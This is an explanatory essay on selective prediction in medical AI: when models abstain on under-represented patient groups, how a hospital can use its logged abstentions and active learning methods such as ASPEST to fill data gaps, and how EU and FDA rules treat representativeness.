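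Whether the missing data can actually be collected matters more. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that a hospital can open its emergency room to everyone by changing its policy, but that no policy can produce an accurate model overnight. They concede that data may also be missing because nobody tried hard enough to collect it, and that Google, which they describe as a $1.5 trillion company, could presumably afford to try harder.

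Their figures imply that melanoma in dark-skinned people and breast cancer in men each account for roughly 3,000 new cases a year in the United States. A tool that predicts survival needs years of follow-up on each man, whereas one that recognises melanoma needs little more than photographs and biopsy results. Lack of data is therefore a better reason for the Cambridge researchers to let their tool abstain than for a rich company building a skin app to do the same.

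A shortage of data is easier to fix when the disease is common. In *The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World*, Vandersluis and Savulescu discuss a tool from Singapore that screens for diabetic eye disease and works less well for the Malay minority than for the Chinese majority. They limit their conclusions to rare conditions and note that there are ample opportunities to collect more data on diabetes.

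Some groups may be too small ever to provide enough data for a model of their own. Vandersluis and Savulescu write that the main danger for these people is that a model will be used on them by accident. Where including a group is possible but expensive, they want developers to keep collecting data even as the returns diminish, with government support if companies can't afford it.

They also accept that selective deployment could weaken incentives. A company allowed to sell a version for the majority has less reason to finish one for everyone else, and can make a vague promise instead. They propose that regulators check that there is a good scientific reason for leaving a group out, and that the company carries out its plan to include the group on time. Without that enforcement, companies could use selective deployment as the excuse that Kalai and Kanade warn about.

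### When the selector misses the people it should protect

A clinic can usually read a patient's sex from the record, but many poorly represented groups are harder to recognise, such as people with an unusual combination of age, ancestry and illness. An OOD detector could in theory find them. Vandersluis and Savulescu doubt that such detectors are reliable enough for high-stakes decisions, and they would delay using the model for anyone if there were no workable way to exclude the people it might harm.

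Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, point out that a selector, like the model itself, can generalise poorly and so fail on the patients who need it most. For example, the model was confident when it was wrong about patients with fluid around the lung but no chest drain. For medium- and high-risk uses, they recommend keeping a person involved whenever the result directly affects a patient, although this reduces the labour that selective prediction saves.

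A selector that works can also cause harm by repeatedly abstaining on people who are already marginalised. Goetz and colleagues note that researchers do something similar when they drop patients with "too many" missing values, using cut-offs that vary widely between studies. People who rarely see a doctor probably have the most missing values, so this may exclude them before training begins.

The argument for excluding men from the Cambridge tool depends on their care staying as good as before. Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025), in *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare*, warns that if models treat most patients, human expertise may decline over the years, while people with rare diseases still need it. Natali (2025) describes how this could begin in medical training, when novices who rely on AI get less practice with difficult cases. Both describe a possible loss of expertise, not a measured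 one. If they are right, the care an excluded group receives gets worse the longer the model excludes it, which is a reason to set an early deadline for collecting the data.

### From an abstention to a training example

A hospital can use its abstentions to find out what data it lacks:

1. Log each abstention with the input, the score, the model version, the site, the device and the answer the model would have given. Add the patient's group where the law allows.
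2. Record the fallback's answer, and have a second reader or a later test check it before using it as a label.
3. Compare each group's and each site's share of the abstentions with its share of all inputs.
4. Find out why some are over-represented.
5. Collect labelled cases there, retrain the model and set a new threshold.
6. Measure coverage and selective accuracy again on fresh cases, and see whether the gap has closed.

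According to Vandersluis and Savulescu, Google's DermAssist already appears to send questionable images to a human before users see a result. They suggest that this practice could become a new source of diverse data.

The table shows an invented log for a model that answers "disease" or "no disease", with each scan counted in one row only.

| Source of scans | Share of all scans | Share of abstentions | Withheld answers that were right | Two readers agree |
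|---|---|---|---|---|
| City hospital, most adults | 80% | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| Rural clinic, most adults | 10% | 25% | 94% | 95% |
| Children | 5% | 15% | 55% | 95% |
| Adults with earlier lung surgery | 5% | 10% | 55% | 60% |

Scans of children are three times as common among the abstentions as among all scans. Two readers nearly always agree about them, but the model's accuracy is little better than chance, so training on more scans of children should help. The model is already accurate on scans from the rural clinic, so the hospital should use the labelled scans from there to correct the score that triggers abstention. The readers disagree about patients who have had lung surgery, so these cases are probably ambiguous and need another kind of test.

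This log omits confident mistakes because the model didn't abstain on them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system with this limitation. The system learns when to pass questions from a language model to human experts, but it receives the right answer only for the questions it passes on, and only after an expert has worked through the queue. A hospital can address this by also having people check a random sample of the cases the model answered. If the model answers 5,000 cases a month and staff check 2% of them, they check 100. A group that makes up 1% of patients would contribute about one case a month to that sample, so the hospital should check a larger share of cases from any group it is worried about.

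The mix of abstained cases can also affect label quality. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found in a user study that people were less accurate on whichever class made up most of the cases they received. After a long run of identical answers, they were more likely to switch to a wrong one. The paper suggests warning people that most of the cases may belong to one class. A hospital could also mix in ordinary cases whose answers it already knows, which would help it measure the readers' accuracy.

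Waiting for abstentions to accumulate can take too long. If people with the darkest skin type were as rare among an app's users as in Google's training samples, about 360,000 people would have to use the app to include 1,000 with that skin type. Working with clinics that treat many such patients would be much quicker.

The labelled abstentions can help train the next model, but certifying that model requires a new random sample, because the abstentions are the cases that the old score ranked lowest.

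### ASPEST and the choice of what to label

Active learning reduces the labeling needed by choosing the cases that should improve a model the most. *ASPEST* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) combined it with selective prediction under distribution shift. One common approach, labeling the cases the model was least sure about, made the retrained model fairly accurate but overconfident, so it accepted too many of its own mistakes. Another, labeling a varied set of cases, made the model less overconfident but also less accurate, so it had to abstain more.

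ASPEST starts with a model trained on the old source and a batch of unlabelled cases from the new one.

1. Fine-tune five copies of the model and average the predictions of snapshots taken along the way.
2. Ask people to label the cases with the smallest gap between the two highest averaged probabilities.
3. Train the five copies on these labels and on the original data, so that they don't forget what they learned before. Start a new average.
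4. Train them further on some of the unlabelled cases for which the top averaged probability is at least 90%, using the averaged probabilities as the targets.
5. Return to step 2 until the labelling budget runs out. The standard version has ten rounds.

Step 4 is called self-training. Its targets keep some of the model's uncertainty, so if the model makes a wrong guess with 91% confidence, training doesn't raise that confidence all the way to 100%.

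In one test, a model trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers in street photographs, and its accuracy fell from 99% to 25%. With the usual confidence score and no new labels, it could classify almost none of the images at the target accuracy of 90%. With 1,000 labels, ASPEST reached the target while leaving about 5% of the images to people, including the 1,000 they had labelled. Ordinary active learning with the same number of labels raised accuracy to 82% at most.

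The gains over other methods were smaller on harder data. The table gives coverage at 80% accuracy after 500 labels. Random selection also used an ensemble of five models.

| New data | Random choice of cases | Best competing method | ASPEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art, after training on photographs | 31% | 32% | 37% |
| Amazon reviews | 34% | 35% | 38% |
| Product data in a table | 71% | 76% | 78% |

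A hospital that can't run ASPEST would therefore still benefit from labeling a few hundred random cases from the new site. None of these tests used medical data, and they measured average performance rather than performance by group. ASPEST also selects cases where the model's scores for its top two labels are close, so it would tend to skip groups on which the model is confidently wrong.

Chen and colleagues assume that people label every case correctly. They warn that biased labels could bias both the model and its abstentions.

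Later work addresses some of these limits. Nishikawa-Toomey and Kirsch (2026) show in *Active Learning of Robust Models* that standard active learning can fail when the mix of groups at deployment differs from the mix available for labelling. Their method chooses cases to make the model work well in every group, and it improved accuracy across groups in their experiments. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) covers systems that receive cases one at a time and must decide whether to call an expert. It traces part of the idea to a 1994 algorithm that requests a label whenever classifiers that fit all the earlier labels disagree. Rejectron similarly uses disagreement to decide when to abstain.

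Choosing which cases to label doesn't always work better than picking them at random. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) compared active learning methods on three-dimensional medical images. Averaged over all settings, only one method beat improved versions of random sampling, and it often did worse than they did on a dataset with many classes when the labelling budget was small. A team should use part of its labelling budget on randomly chosen cases, which provide a baseline for comparison and the random sample it needs for its audit.

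If real cases are too rare or too expensive to collect, synthetic ones may help. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained an image generator and added its images to the training data. In a test with at most 100 real skin images from the less common sex, this improved the detection rate for high-risk conditions by 27% on familiar data and by 64% on data from another population. The generator was also trained on unlabelled images from the new sources, so abstained cases could be useful even before anyone labels them. They don't propose synthetic images as a replacement for collecting representative data. A team should still test the resulting model on real patients.

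### Missing labels, privacy and noise

Labels are likely to be scarcest for patients who have the worst care to fall back on when the model abstains. Suppose a city hospital and a rural clinic each produce 200 abstentions a month, and 90% of the city patients but only 50% of the rural ones return for a second test. The hospital gains 180 labels and the clinic 100, so the next model may improve most for patients who already had better care. The rural patients who return may also be sicker than those who don't, which would make the disease look more common than it is. Paying for transport or home visits may improve the model more than a better rule for choosing which cases to label. The log should never record "no disease" for a patient who did not return.

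The log also creates privacy risks. The only man with breast cancer at a small clinic is easy to identify, even without his name. But a hospital can't check abstentions by ethnicity unless it knows patients' ethnicity, which EU law treats as specially protected data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened an exception so that organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as those that develop them, may process such data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and under safeguards.

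Active learning can waste a labeling budget on ambiguous cases, because selecting inputs by uncertainty favors those whose true odds are close to even. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents an algorithm that avoids this by abstaining only on inputs that are close to a coin flip. Each abstention counts as slightly less error than a random guess would average. Under this scoring, the number of labels needed grows with a power of log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated excess error. Cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% doubles that logarithm but multiplies 1/ε by a hundred. In practice, this means that more labels for a type of case aren't worth buying once careful readers keep disagreeing about it.

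### What medical-device rules require

The EU's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. This duty doesn't yet apply to AI in medical devices. The July 2026 amendments delayed it by twelve months (*Digital Omnibus on AI*), to 2 August 2028 (Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced*). The EU also allowed the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

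Michelle Tarver, who heads the medical device centre at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said in April 2026 that developers must train AI on data that reflects the people it is intended for and should validate it in that population, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, from January 2025, is more detailed, but it is a draft with nonbinding recommendations. Tarver said the agency planned a final version. AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

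Both approaches measure representativeness against the intended use, so a company may be able to comply by narrowing that use, for example to women only. Narrowing the use at least makes the exclusion visible. If a model is approved for everybody but abstains on most dark-skinned patients, the exclusion is less visible, and a regulator would notice it only if it asked for coverage by group.

The FDA has made it easier to retrain a device on new data. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes final guidance that lets a manufacturer get planned changes authorised in advance and then make them without a new application, if it follows the plan exactly. The plan could specify how many labelled scans of children the company will collect and how well the updated model must perform on them before release.

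### Signs that an abstention is temporary

A team that plans to close a gap should state the gap, the deadline and the budget, not just say that it is "working to improve diversity". For example, a hospital could announce in January that its model answers for 30% of children and 80% of adults, fund the collection of 600 checked scans of children by July, and aim to answer for 60% of children by December. If only 50 scans have arrived by July, anyone can see that the collection is failing, and there is still time to fix it.

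The hospital should publish each group's coverage and selective accuracy together, because it could reach 60% coverage simply by lowering the threshold. Missing the deadline should also have a consequence, such as a lower payment to the developer. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that patients deserve to know why a model excludes them and when that will change. It may never change for a group too small to train on or for cases too ambiguous to settle, in which case the hospital should fund the human fallback as a permanent service.
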